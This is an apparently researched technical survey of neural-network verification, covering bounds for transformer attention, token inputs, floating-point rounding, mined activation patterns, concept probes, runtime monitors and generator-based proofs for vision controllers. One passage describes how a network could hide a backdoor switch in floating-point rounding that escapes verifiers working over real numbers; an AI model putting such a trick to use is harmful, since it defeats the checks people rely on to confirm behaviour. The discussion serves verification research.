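Transformers add operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. An attention score is a sum of products q·k, where q comes from one token's query and k from another token's key. A ReLU becomes exactly linear on each side when a tool splits its input range at zero, but a product of two varying numbers stays nonlinear however finely the tool splits their ranges. More splitting therefore shrinks the error of a linear approximation but never removes it.

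If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k, so both are valid linear upper bounds. The smaller value gives the tighter bound. For example, if q = 1 and k = 0, the product is 0, so the bound k is exact, while the bound q gives 1. Keeping both bounds for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially, so an earlier method always used the same one.

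Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to choose between them. The smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k), so the choice between two bounds becomes a ReLU, and the usual methods for ReLUs apply. Replacing that ReLU with a line of slope α gives the upper bound

q·k ≤ (1 − α)q + αk,

which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. The tool can then tune α for each product, just as other verifiers tune the slopes of ordinary ReLUs.

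They tested it on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative, with 140 queries for each. A query asks how far the vector for one word can move without changing the classification. The tuned method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's on six-layer models, but did about the same on some one-layer models. This fits the idea that the looseness of the bounds builds up with depth. The average times per query on movie reviews, using two GPUs, were:

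| Model | Earlier method | Tuned bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 s | 281 s |

Verifying a six-layer classifier takes about 16 minutes per query. Such classifiers read a whole sentence and output one label, whereas a chatbot generates text one token at a time.

Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to one, also makes verification harder. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so every weight depends on every score. The weights then multiply the value vectors, which also vary, so the verifier must bound another set of products.

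Standard layer normalization also divides by the standard deviation of a token's activations, which depends on the input. Liu and colleagues used a simplified normalization that leaves out the variance, and the vision transformer benchmark also uses simplified networks. A proof about such a model doesn't carry over to a version with standard normalization, because that version computes a different function.

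These difficulties don't prove that verification can't scale. Tighter bounds on products and softmax would help, and so would model designs that avoid operations that are hard to bound. But a verifier for an existing model has to handle whatever operations the model's developers chose.

### Inputs made of tokens

Even with perfect bounds for attention, someone would still have to describe the set of prompts to verify. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000²⁰ sequences of length 20, or about 10⁹⁴. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, as a matter of principle, a verifier that can only query a model, without looking inside, may have to try every sequence in the set to be sure that a property holds for all of them.

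A verifier with access to the weights can routinely check a box of pixel values containing infinitely many images, because a few inequalities describe the whole box. Sets of words have no comparable description. The model assigns each token a vector, and these vectors are isolated points, with points between them that don't correspond to any token.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe a small version of this problem, in which an input can only be "no" or "yes", encoded as 0 or 1. A specification can list the two values as separate cases, but each extra case makes verification take much more computation. It can instead allow every value from 0 to 1, which takes less computation but includes meaningless values such as 0.97. Verification may then fail because of an input that can never occur.

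With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, listing every possible input means considering 50,000 options at each position. A box around all the token vectors is so large that a useful property would probably fail somewhere inside it. A small ball around one word's vector is easier to handle, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain few other meaningful words. A successful proof might then not cover replacing "good" with "great". They suggest combining their verifier with methods that draw a box around a set of meaningful alternatives.

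Agarwal and colleagues instead propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that naturally handles sequences. Each token moves the automaton between states, and each move has a numerical weight. To score a sequence, the automaton multiplies the weights along each possible path and adds up the products. Automata are useful here because algorithms already exist for comparing them, simplifying them and checking their properties.

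The translation starts from a transformer with a single attention layer. For a given final token, attention is a weighted average, which a program can compute by reading the sequence once and keeping two running totals. The translation then builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a sequence and a column for every possible ending, where each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If the table has rank r, meaning that all its rows can be written as weighted sums of r of them, then an automaton with r states reproduces the model exactly on sequences up to a chosen length. An automaton with fewer states only approximates the model, with an error that depends on how much of the table it leaves out.

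The method doesn't scale because its table becomes too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beginnings of at most two tokens already give 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer, and they argue that the exponential growth isn't specific to their construction. They also propose a statistical test that samples from a model and checks whether its distribution is close to that of a known automaton. The number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible sequences, so long texts are a problem for this test too.

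### The program that actually runs

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0 and (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1, although both equal 1 in exact arithmetic.

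Such differences are usually tiny, but an attacker can exploit them. A network could use a sum like this as a switch that stays off in exact arithmetic and turns on in the deployed program. Cordeiro and colleagues cite networks with backdoors that are undetectable to anyone who ignores numerical precision. They also cite an algorithm that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers have certified over the real numbers. The proofs in those cases can be mathematically correct, but they apply to a slightly different function from the one that runs.

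A verifier would need to match the order of the network's operations as well as its number format. The standard file format for networks doesn't specify that order. Parallel hardware can change it between runs, and the software may select a different algorithm for the same layer. General-purpose software verifiers could in principle check the low-level code, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools struggle with the size and complexity of neural network programs. Networks that use integers avoid some of these problems, because the order of additions makes no difference as long as the numbers don't overflow, but they need different verification methods.

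The 2026 competition changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to a slightly weaker version of it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must meet its constraints exactly, and the output must violate the property with no tolerance when the organizers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers can't use its answer to penalize a tool that reported a proof.

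The new rule makes the scoring consistent, but Ladner and colleagues note that a borderline counterexample can still be valid in one environment and invalid in another. The rule also doesn't check reported proofs. The verifier Marabou can produce proofs for a separate program to check, and one such checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. This guards against mistakes in the verifier, but the network in the proof still differs from the network on the device.

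Rounding error makes verification require more computation, but it doesn't make verification impossible in principle. A computer runs a definite program on a finite set of inputs, so there is always a fact about what it does. But a verifier has to account for the rounding, and possibly for every order of operations the hardware might use, in a calculation that is already demanding.

### What a faster verifier would leave undone

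Even if engineers solved all the problems of speed and precision, verifying the network would be only the first of three steps into which Cordeiro and colleagues break a proof about a complete system. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, the first step is to prove a property of the network, whose inputs and outputs are only lists of numbers. The second is to show that any network with this property responds correctly to actual pedestrians, given how the camera turns a scene into numbers. The third is to show that the car brakes in time if the network responds correctly.

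A faster verifier can prove a given property sooner, but it doesn't help choose the right property, and for images nobody knows how to write that property down. Even if a team proved local robustness around every image in a dataset of millions, the proofs wouldn't cover a pedestrian on a street missing from the dataset.

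## Can preconditions be read from a network's activations?

Nobody can write "a pedestrian is in view" as a formula over pixels, but it is easy to write a condition on the intermediate values a trained network computes before producing its output. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find such conditions automatically and then try to prove them with a verifier. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University have since built the method into a public tool, described in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025).

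### From activations to a rule

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. Its two inputs feed the units

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

which in turn feed

k₁ = ReLU(0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂),  k₂ = ReLU(−0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂).

The scores of the two classes are y₁ = k₁ − k₂ and y₂ = k₂ − k₁. The postcondition is that class 1 has the higher score, y₁ > y₂.

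The first step is to run some example inputs and record which units in a chosen layer are on:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Class 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The second step is to fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that predicts the last column from the two before it. Each path through the tree is a layer pattern, a condition on the activations of one layer. The method keeps only pure paths, on which all the examples have the same outcome, such as "h₁ on and h₂ off", where class 1 wins on both examples. It discards "h₁ on and h₂ on" because (1, 0) and (4, 3) have different outcomes.

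The third step is to ask a solver whether the pattern always implies the postcondition:

∀x: σ(F_l(x)) ⇒ P(F(x)).

Here F_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l, σ is the pattern and P is the postcondition. The pattern "h₁ on and h₂ off" guarantees the postcondition. Since h₂ is 0, k₁ equals 0.5h₁, which is positive, and k₂ is 0, so y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative. The rule came from two examples, but it holds for every input with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

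The solver is necessary because a path can be pure by chance. The shorter pattern "h₂ off" is also pure on these five examples, but it doesn't guarantee class 1 in general. The input (−1, 0) turns both units off, so both scores are 0 and class 1 doesn't win.

A pattern in the first layer describes a single region of inputs with straight edges. A pattern in a deeper layer can combine many such regions, so it can group inputs that look different but the network treats alike. Gopinath and colleagues also tried fixing units in every layer up to a chosen layer, which always gives a single region but often a tiny one. On a network that reads handwritten digits, several of these conditions held for only one or two of the 60,000 training images, while a pattern of six units in the seventh layer held for 5,145.

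### Splitting a hard proof in two

Suppose an engineer has written a contract A ⇒ B for the whole network. The contract holds if every input that satisfies A produces the pattern σ at layer l, and σ guarantees B. The proof of A ⇒ σ involves only the layers up to l. The proof of σ ⇒ B has fewer cases to check because σ already fixes the states of some ReLUs. The pattern serves as an invariant, much like the equation in the braking loop.

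Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the ACAS Xu networks. The contract required the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and within certain ranges of angle and speed. Reluplex took about 31 minutes to prove this directly. They mined a pattern from the fifth of the six hidden layers that covered all 195 training inputs meeting the contract's input conditions. But they had to strengthen the pattern so that it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units before the solver could prove that it implied the advisory. That proof took five minutes, and proving that the input conditions implied the pattern took two, for a total of seven.

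Reluplex timed out after 12 hours on a second contract. The mined pattern covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 training inputs in the region, so the team split the region into many pieces and checked them in parallel. The longest check took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

A pattern that fixes 48 of 50 units summarizes very little, but it can still save time. The comparison is dated, though, because the best tools in the 2026 competition settled every ACAS Xu query within two minutes. We can't tell from an experiment with Reluplex whether mined patterns would help these tools on harder networks.

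### Two rules for handwritten digits

Prophecy automates these steps and also allows patterns with thresholds, such as "unit 5 is above 2,202.6". Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small digit classifier whose last two layers have 32 and 10 units. The postcondition is that the chosen digit scores higher than each of the other nine.

| | Rule for digit 5 | Rule for digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
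| Layer | 10 units | 32 units |
| Conditions | thresholds | on or off |
| Training images that fit | 4,332 | 917 |
| Test precision | 100% | 95% |
| Test recall | 78% | 18% |
| Proved against | all 9 rival digits | 6 of 9, then timeouts |
| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

Precision is the share of rule-fitting images that the network correctly labels with that digit. Recall is the share of correctly labeled images of that digit that fit the rule.

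The rule for 5 looks much better, but it is closer to a tautology. Its layer has ten units, apparently the scores of the ten digits. The rule requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to be below 1,779. For those eight, comparing the thresholds is enough to confirm the postcondition, without knowing how the network reads an image. Only unit 9 could score higher than unit 5, since its limit is 2,664. The 2019 paper had already noted that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting. The rule for 2 comes from one layer earlier, so it reveals more about how the network works, but it covers far fewer images and the solver couldn't finish the proof.

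Even the successful proof doesn't cover every image that fits the rule. Prophecy takes the training images that fit, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each unit in the layer, and has the verifier Marabou search only within those ranges. If all 4,332 training images that fit are black in one corner, the proof doesn't cover an image with a gray pixel there, even if that image fits the rule. The 78 percent figure refers to test images that fit the rule, and the proof may not apply to all of them.

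When the solver finds a counterexample or times out, Prophecy shrinks the region. It first fixes the layer's activations to those of a single training image. If the proof still fails, it fixes the pixels too. This last attempt always succeeds, because it amounts to running the network on one image whose label is already known. Saying that Prophecy proved a rule therefore means little without stating the region. The solver proved the rule for 5 on the first attempt, over the full box.

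Prophecy mined these rules from images that the network labels correctly, but the solver can check only that the network outputs 5. The formula does not require the image to show a 5.

### A much larger model

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They wanted rules for telling, from the activations at one layer, whether CLIP had labeled a picture of a car or truck correctly. They had 497 pictures and 263,168 activations for each, so a decision tree could easily find conditions that fit the training pictures by chance.

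That seems to be what happened. The rule for correct labels had 100 percent precision on the training pictures but 67 percent on the test pictures. The published percentages imply that the test set had 100 correctly labeled pictures and 49 mislabeled ones, so approving every picture would also have been right 67 percent of the time. The rule for mislabeled pictures caught 4 of the 49. Gopinath and colleagues see potential in these rules, but they report no proofs for them, and the test results don't support much optimism. In a second experiment, the rule for correctly labeled cars reached 59 percent precision, where guessing would give about 34. The activations therefore carry some usable information, though perhaps mostly about whether the picture shows a car.

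### One pattern for a whole class

Geng, Le and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, build patterns without a decision tree. They run all the training images of one digit and keep each unit that is nearly always on, or nearly always off. The result is a neural activation pattern, which can include units from every layer. A single setting determines how consistent a unit must be. Lowering it admits more units, so the pattern becomes stricter and fewer images fit. For the 1,135 test images of the digit 1:

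| Required agreement in training | Test images that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 99% |
| 99% | 959 | 84% |
| 95% | 456 | 40% |
| 90% | 126 | 11% |

Marabou proved that the network labels every image that fits the 99 percent pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. This proof covers the whole input space. Small neighborhoods around the training images contain none of the test images, because two drawings of the same digit differ by far more than the changes that verifiers can check. For the other digits, between 71 and 82 percent of test images fit their digit's pattern. Marabou also proved that no image can fit the patterns of two digits at once, which isn't true of the looser 100 percent patterns.

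The pattern for 1 is better thought of as a definition of what this network treats as a typical 1. Geng and colleagues suggest that it could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit itself, but it falls short of that in three ways. It refers to the units of one network, so it doesn't apply to other networks. It leaves out 16 percent of the test images of 1s. The region it describes can also contain meaningless images, which the proof guarantees the network will also classify as 1s.

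The same caution applies to combining patterns with local robustness. For each of seven digit images, a small change was known to fool the network. With the 99 percent pattern added as a condition, the verifier proved six of them robust to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, six times the largest change in the original benchmark. The altered images still fool the network, but the new property doesn't cover them because they don't fit the pattern. On a network for small color photographs, the verifier used the 90 percent pattern and proved three of seven cases at ten times the usual bound, but each proof ruled out only one wrong label.

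A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), looks for patterns with as few units as possible. It calls a learned pattern a candidate specification until a verifier proves it, a sensible term for the output of any of these methods.

### Working backward from the output

An engineer would find a condition on the inputs easier to read than a list of units, at least when each input is a named quantity. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) try to derive such conditions from the weights in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*. Their tool, DeepInfer, starts with a postcondition on the output, such as a score of at least 0.95, and works backward through the layers. The idea comes from Dijkstra's weakest precondition, the most permissive condition on a program's input that guarantees the postcondition.

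For a layer that outputs y = x₁ − x₂ and a postcondition y ≥ 1, the weakest precondition is x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. DeepInfer instead uses a least-squares inverse of the weights to produce a separate limit for each input. The inverse turns 1 into (½, −½), so the limits are x₁ ≥ ½ and x₂ ≥ −½. The input (½, ½) meets both limits but gives y = 0, so the limits don't guarantee the postcondition, even though they are called preconditions.

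DeepInfer instead uses the preconditions as a statistical signal. It counts how often new data violate each precondition, compares the counts with an average from validation data, and marks the prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain. On 29 small models for tabular data, such as medical and credit records, Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.84 for the more accurate models. An earlier tool, SelfChecker, scored 0.59 and 0.52.

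These scores treat correct predictions as the positive class, so a tool that approves every prediction has perfect recall. One diabetes model was wrong about 34 of 153 patients, and DeepInfer caught one of those errors, according to the counts used to calculate the scores. Approving every prediction would have given almost the same F1 score. In another table in the paper, DeepInfer rejects 43 of the 153 predictions, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. A replication, *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024), also found random variation in DeepInfer's inference step and two models swapped in its published files. DeepInfer's results are much weaker evidence for a contract than a proved layer pattern is.

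### Descriptions or requirements?

All of these methods derive rules from what a network already does, so they can turn its mistakes into rules. For example, Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their digit network misread as a 2, and derived from it a box of similar images that the network misreads in the same way. "If the image is in this box, the output is 2" has the form of a contract, and a solver can prove it, but no engineer would want it as a requirement. Likewise, a network that recognizes fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them might yield a provable rule about the units that detect fingers.

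Choosing a better postcondition doesn't always help. Gopinath and colleagues also used Prophecy on a network that predicts the noise from an airfoil, and they wanted its error to stay below 0.192. They could check this on recorded data, but the true noise level for a new input is unknown. They therefore used the solver to check a weaker condition, that the output stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen on the training inputs that fit the rule. A prediction can meet this condition and still be far from the true noise level.

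The objection is correct, so mined rules shouldn't be treated as requirements by default. Requirements have to come from somewhere else. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from reference algorithms that do the same job as the network. Engineers can check these rules against their knowledge of the field, and the rules can apply to other networks. But this works only where a good reference algorithm exists, and there isn't one for recognizing pedestrians.

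Mined rules can still be useful even if they aren't requirements. When a pattern σ is only a step in a proof, the engineer supplies A and B, so a bad pattern can't lead to a false conclusion. If σ captures a fault that violates B, then σ ⇒ B is false and a sound solver won't prove it. The engineer loses some computing time and tries another pattern.

Mined rules could also help engineers compare versions of a network. If a rule held before retraining and fails afterward, the network's behavior has changed, and engineers should decide whether the change is an improvement. This works best for rules about inputs, because layer patterns refer to particular units, and retraining can change what those units respond to. Engineers might have to mine layer patterns again for each version.

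Finally, an engineer can treat mined rules as candidates to accept or reject. On ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues found that at one distance and pair of angles, the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this rule was valid and new to them. That is encouraging, but the paper reports no rejected rules, so it's hard to tell how demanding the review was. Many of the candidates are also very narrow. Of the 20 regions in the paper's appendix, 16 fix the other aircraft's heading at a single exact value, so they don't cover an aircraft whose heading is slightly different.

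The experts could judge these rules because each input was a distance, an angle or a speed. The rule for the digit 2 is a list of units and their on-or-off states, and a reviewer can't accept or reject it without knowing what those units respond to.

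## Can human concepts serve as conditions in a specification?

A specification can start from a requirement that an engineer would recognize, instead of from rules mined from a network's units. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for a self-driving car: if the road in the image bends strongly to the right, the network's output must never be to steer strongly to the left.

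The second half is easy to formalize, because steering is a number and "strongly left" can mean beyond some threshold. As with "a pedestrian is in view", nobody knows how to define the first half in terms of pixels, since the bend may appear in sun or rain, or with a truck hiding part of the lane. The condition can't be left out, because the car has to steer left on some roads. And a verifier that can choose any pixel values always finds counterexamples that look nothing like a camera image, such as pictures without texture.

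Researchers therefore replace the concept with something a tool can compute, and then have to show that the replacement matches the concept.

### A probe as the precondition

Cheng and colleagues studied a network built by Audi that reads a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the car. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and a small classifier learns to reproduce those labels from the activations of a layer near the output. The paper calls this classifier an input property characterizer, but it is a probe. The verifier then looks for a vector of activations h at that layer such that

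probe(h) = yes  and  rest(h) = strongly left,

where "rest" stands for the layers after h. If there is no such vector, the network never steers strongly left when the probe reports a right bend. The verifier can ignore all the earlier layers, so the problem stays small even if the network is large.

Many activation vectors don't correspond to any image, so the team searches only within the ranges seen on the training images. Sometimes they also limit the search by how much neighboring units differed on those images. If two units both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, this second limit excludes the pair (0, 1), which the ranges alone would allow. The proof doesn't apply outside these limits, so the car needs a runtime monitor, which is code that checks the activations during driving and warns when they leave the limits.

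Using data from one stretch of a German motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the probe reports a right bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight in that case, and they suspect the network itself is the reason.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a separate detector network that reads the image directly. Their example is "if the detector finds a stop sign, the driving network must decelerate". They recommend training the detector on different data, so that the two networks don't make the same mistakes, and suggest that regulators could supply such detectors. But the verifier has to analyze both networks starting from the pixels, so the experiments used tiny networks and traffic sign images of 16 by 16 pixels.

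The verifier proved that whenever the detector finds a particular sign, the main network labels it correctly. Xie and colleagues believe this was true only because the detector never found the sign at such a low resolution. If so, the property holds automatically, like a contract whose assumption is never met. An engineer can catch this by first using the verifier to search for an input on which the detector finds the sign.

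### What a missed pedestrian does to the proof

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network brakes whenever a probe reports a pedestrian. The engineers test the probe on 100,000 images, 2,000 of which show a pedestrian. It misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and gives a false alarm on 1 in 100 of the other images.

| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reports a pedestrian | 1,980 | 980 |
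| Probe reports none | 20 | 97,020 |

The proof covers only the top row. On the 20 missed pedestrians, the network might brake every time or never.

Cheng and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images that meet the condition but that the probe misses. They also require the network to behave safely on any missed images in the probe's training data. Here γ is 20 in 100,000, which gives 99.98 percent. But for a person crossing the road, the relevant figure is 99 percent, the share of images meeting the condition that the probe detects. Adding images of empty roads would raise the 99.98 percent figure without making pedestrians safer.

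The proof also implies that the network brakes on the 980 images where the probe wrongly reports a pedestrian. A better network that didn't brake on those images would fail verification.

The miss rate is an estimate. With 20 misses in 2,000, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 percent, assuming the images are independent and new ones come from the same source. The estimate may not hold at night or in another country. Video frames aren't independent, since a probe that misses someone in one frame will often miss the same person in the next.

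Engineers can lower the probe's threshold to miss fewer pedestrians, but this causes more false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) compares two ways to set such a threshold. One maximizes overall agreement with the true labels. The other, a conformal threshold, uses held-out examples to guarantee a high detection rate without assuming a particular distribution, though new data must resemble the held-out data. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) handles the problem of similar frames by defining one version of its guarantee over whole episodes. With the stated probability, the bound must hold at every moment the monitor covers.

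The cases the probe misses could also be the most dangerous ones. The probe reads the same activations as the network's last layers, so if the earlier layers fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, both will probably fail on that image. A separate detector is less likely to fail on the same images as the network.

### Does the network use the concept?

Cheng and colleagues also tried to build a probe for vehicles in adjacent lanes, but it did little better than chance. They suggest that layers near the output discard information the network doesn't need. If so, the network's output can't respond to those vehicles, which matters to anyone writing a requirement about them. But a larger probe might have found the information.

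A successful probe can be harder to interpret. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, that have equal values between 0 and 1 on every training image. The steering command equals a, where 0 is hard left and 1 is hard right, and b has no effect. A probe reports a right bend when b is above 0.5, and it is correct on every training image. The requirement is that the command be at least 0.4 on right bends.

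If the verifier is given only the range of each unit, it finds the counterexample a = 0, b = 1. If it is also given the constraint that the units never differ by more than 0.1, then a must be above 0.4 whenever b is above 0.5, and the proof succeeds. This proof is valid, but it depends on a correlation in the training data. Perhaps b responds to a noise barrier that happens to stand beside every right bend on this motorway, in which case the probe would miss the bends on a road without barriers.

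An intervention can show which of the two units affects the steering. Setting b to 0 leaves the steering unchanged, while setting a to 0 turns the car hard left. A weakness of this test is that a = 1 with b = 0 may be a combination that no image produces.

The proof requires only that the probe be right about the road and that the activations stay within their limits. It holds even if the network doesn't use what the probe reads. If the intervention shows that the steering does depend on the probed quantity, the proof means that the last layers respond properly to a bend that the earlier layers have detected. Testing is still needed to find out whether the earlier layers detect bends reliably.

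### Concepts without labeled images

A probe needs labeled images for each new concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by using CLIP, a model trained to turn matching images and captions into vectors that point in similar directions. To represent "metallic", they average the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between this average and the image's vector. A specification can then require that when the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger than "ears", which checks whether the network has a sensible reason for its answer.

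The network they wanted to check was a separate image classifier, ResNet18. They therefore fitted a translation z = Mw + d from the classifier's activations w to CLIP's image vectors z. It accounts for 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. If u and v are the vectors for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1, the condition is

(z·u)/|z| > (z·v)/|z|,  or  (Mw + d)·(u − v) > 0.

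The length of z cancels, which leaves a linear condition on w. The classifier's last layer is also linear, so an ordinary solver can check each specification in seconds.

The properties held only in small regions of activation space. Mangal and colleagues tried a box around the activations of all images that the classifier labels "truck", and 11 smaller boxes based on mined layer patterns. Every specification held on two of the smaller boxes, but each of those two contained only a single point. A violation could mean that the classifier has a bad reason for its answer, that the translation is inaccurate, or that the box contains activations no real image produces. The team often found that the last was the cause.

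The translation can also go wrong. In one reported example, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognized the plane when it read the image directly, but the translated vector was classified as a ship. So the translation can carry over the classifier's mistakes. That may be useful for studying why a network chose a label, but it is a problem for a precondition meant to describe the actual scene.

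Sparse autoencoders are another source of concepts. These networks are trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers name the features afterward, often by looking at which inputs activate them. A verifier could in principle use "this feature's activation is above 0.5" as a condition, but no published proof seems to do this.

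One concern is that the features vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30 percent of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with few features can be much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), one with 15 features had an average match of 93 percent across five runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that different runs can recover the same region of activation space even when individual features don't reappear. A condition on a group of features might therefore be more reproducible than a condition on one.

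A contract can name one fixed autoencoder, so this instability wouldn't invalidate a proof. The larger risk is that a feature doesn't track the concept it is named after. In one realistic setup in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), 77 percent of the features that researchers would have matched to a concept by correlation may have been responding to noise. The paper advises against triggering automated actions from a feature's raw activation. It recommends separate causal tests for using a feature to monitor a model and for using it to steer one, because in five cases a feature passed one test and scored zero on the other. A feature used in a precondition needs the monitoring test, because it has to track the concept. The paper also recommends repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the autoencoder.

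### Moving the concept to the input

A tool can also use a concept to decide which pixels may change. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes sentences such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model picks out the object, "beak", and the operation, "occlude". An object detector then draws a box around the beak in one image. If the user approves the box, the tool writes a query in which only the pixels inside it vary.

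The language models identified the object and the operation correctly in 85 to 100 percent of cases, but no single configuration found the object in the image more than 55 percent of the time. In 83 percent of cases, at least one of the four configurations succeeded, but someone would have to know which one to trust. These mistakes are easier to catch than a probe's, because the user can see the box. But the resulting proof covers only one bird photo, so this approach can't express a requirement about every road that bends right.

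An image generator can cover many more scenes. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied one to an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. They trained the generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images, along with a second network that learned to tell generated images from simulator images. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading, and two extra numbers for other variation, such as where the centerline's dashes fall. Connecting its output to the steering network gives a combined network with four inputs. The condition "within 10 meters of the centerline and 10 degrees of the runway's direction" is then a pair of inequalities on the first two inputs.

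The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering commands over every image the generator could produce, then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of starting states, though not when it starts near the edge and points outward. If it starts within the limits above, it reaches a small region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there.

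These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured what it leaves out by computing the distance from each training image to the closest generated one. The distances revealed that one generator had failed to learn parts of the centerline. But the training images came from one 200-meter section of a simulated runway, so small distances are little evidence that a generator covers conditions such as snow. Even if two images match closely, the network may give different steering commands for them, because small changes in an image can alter its output.

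According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the team also had to simplify the problem by reducing color images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16 and replacing the first generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the strongest results so far, for a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. The car starts up to 60 meters away at up to 30 m/s, and the paper divides these starting states into 10,000 cells. With an existing grayscale generator, an earlier method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided. The new method decided all 10,000 in 1,043 GPU-hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. Most of those failures are probably unavoidable. The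 car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so by the stopping-distance formula v²/(2a), no controller could stop it in time from about 32 percent of the starting states.

For color images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. An engineer can therefore tell which conditions a proof covers, which isn't possible when those inputs are arbitrary numbers. The method has so far decided over 80 percent of the cells, and nearly all the rest have not yet been analyzed. To reduce the computation needed for verification, the team replaced the attention-based part of the network that estimates distance with a simpler one, although the original estimates distance more than twice as accurately.

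No formal result connects either generator to a real camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), whose generator produces one image per state, has the same limitation. The paper suggests a statistical bound on how far the simulated and real trajectories diverge, but leaves this to future work.

### Why not just test the network?

Engineers with 2,000 labeled pedestrian images could skip the probe and test the braking network directly, which would give a better estimate of its average failure rate on familiar images. If the proof holds and the activations stay within their limits, every failure must be among the 20 pedestrians that the probe missed. If the network fails on two of them, direct testing gives a failure rate of 0.1 percent, while from the proof and the probe's miss rate the engineers could conclude only that the rate is at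 most 1 percent.

The proof covers cases that nobody tested, because within the recorded limits it applies to every combination of activations for which the probe reports a pedestrian. The engineers can also reuse the probe for other requirements about pedestrians without labeling more images. With a generator, a proof can cover every starting position and every sequence of generated images, while a simulation covers one run at a time.

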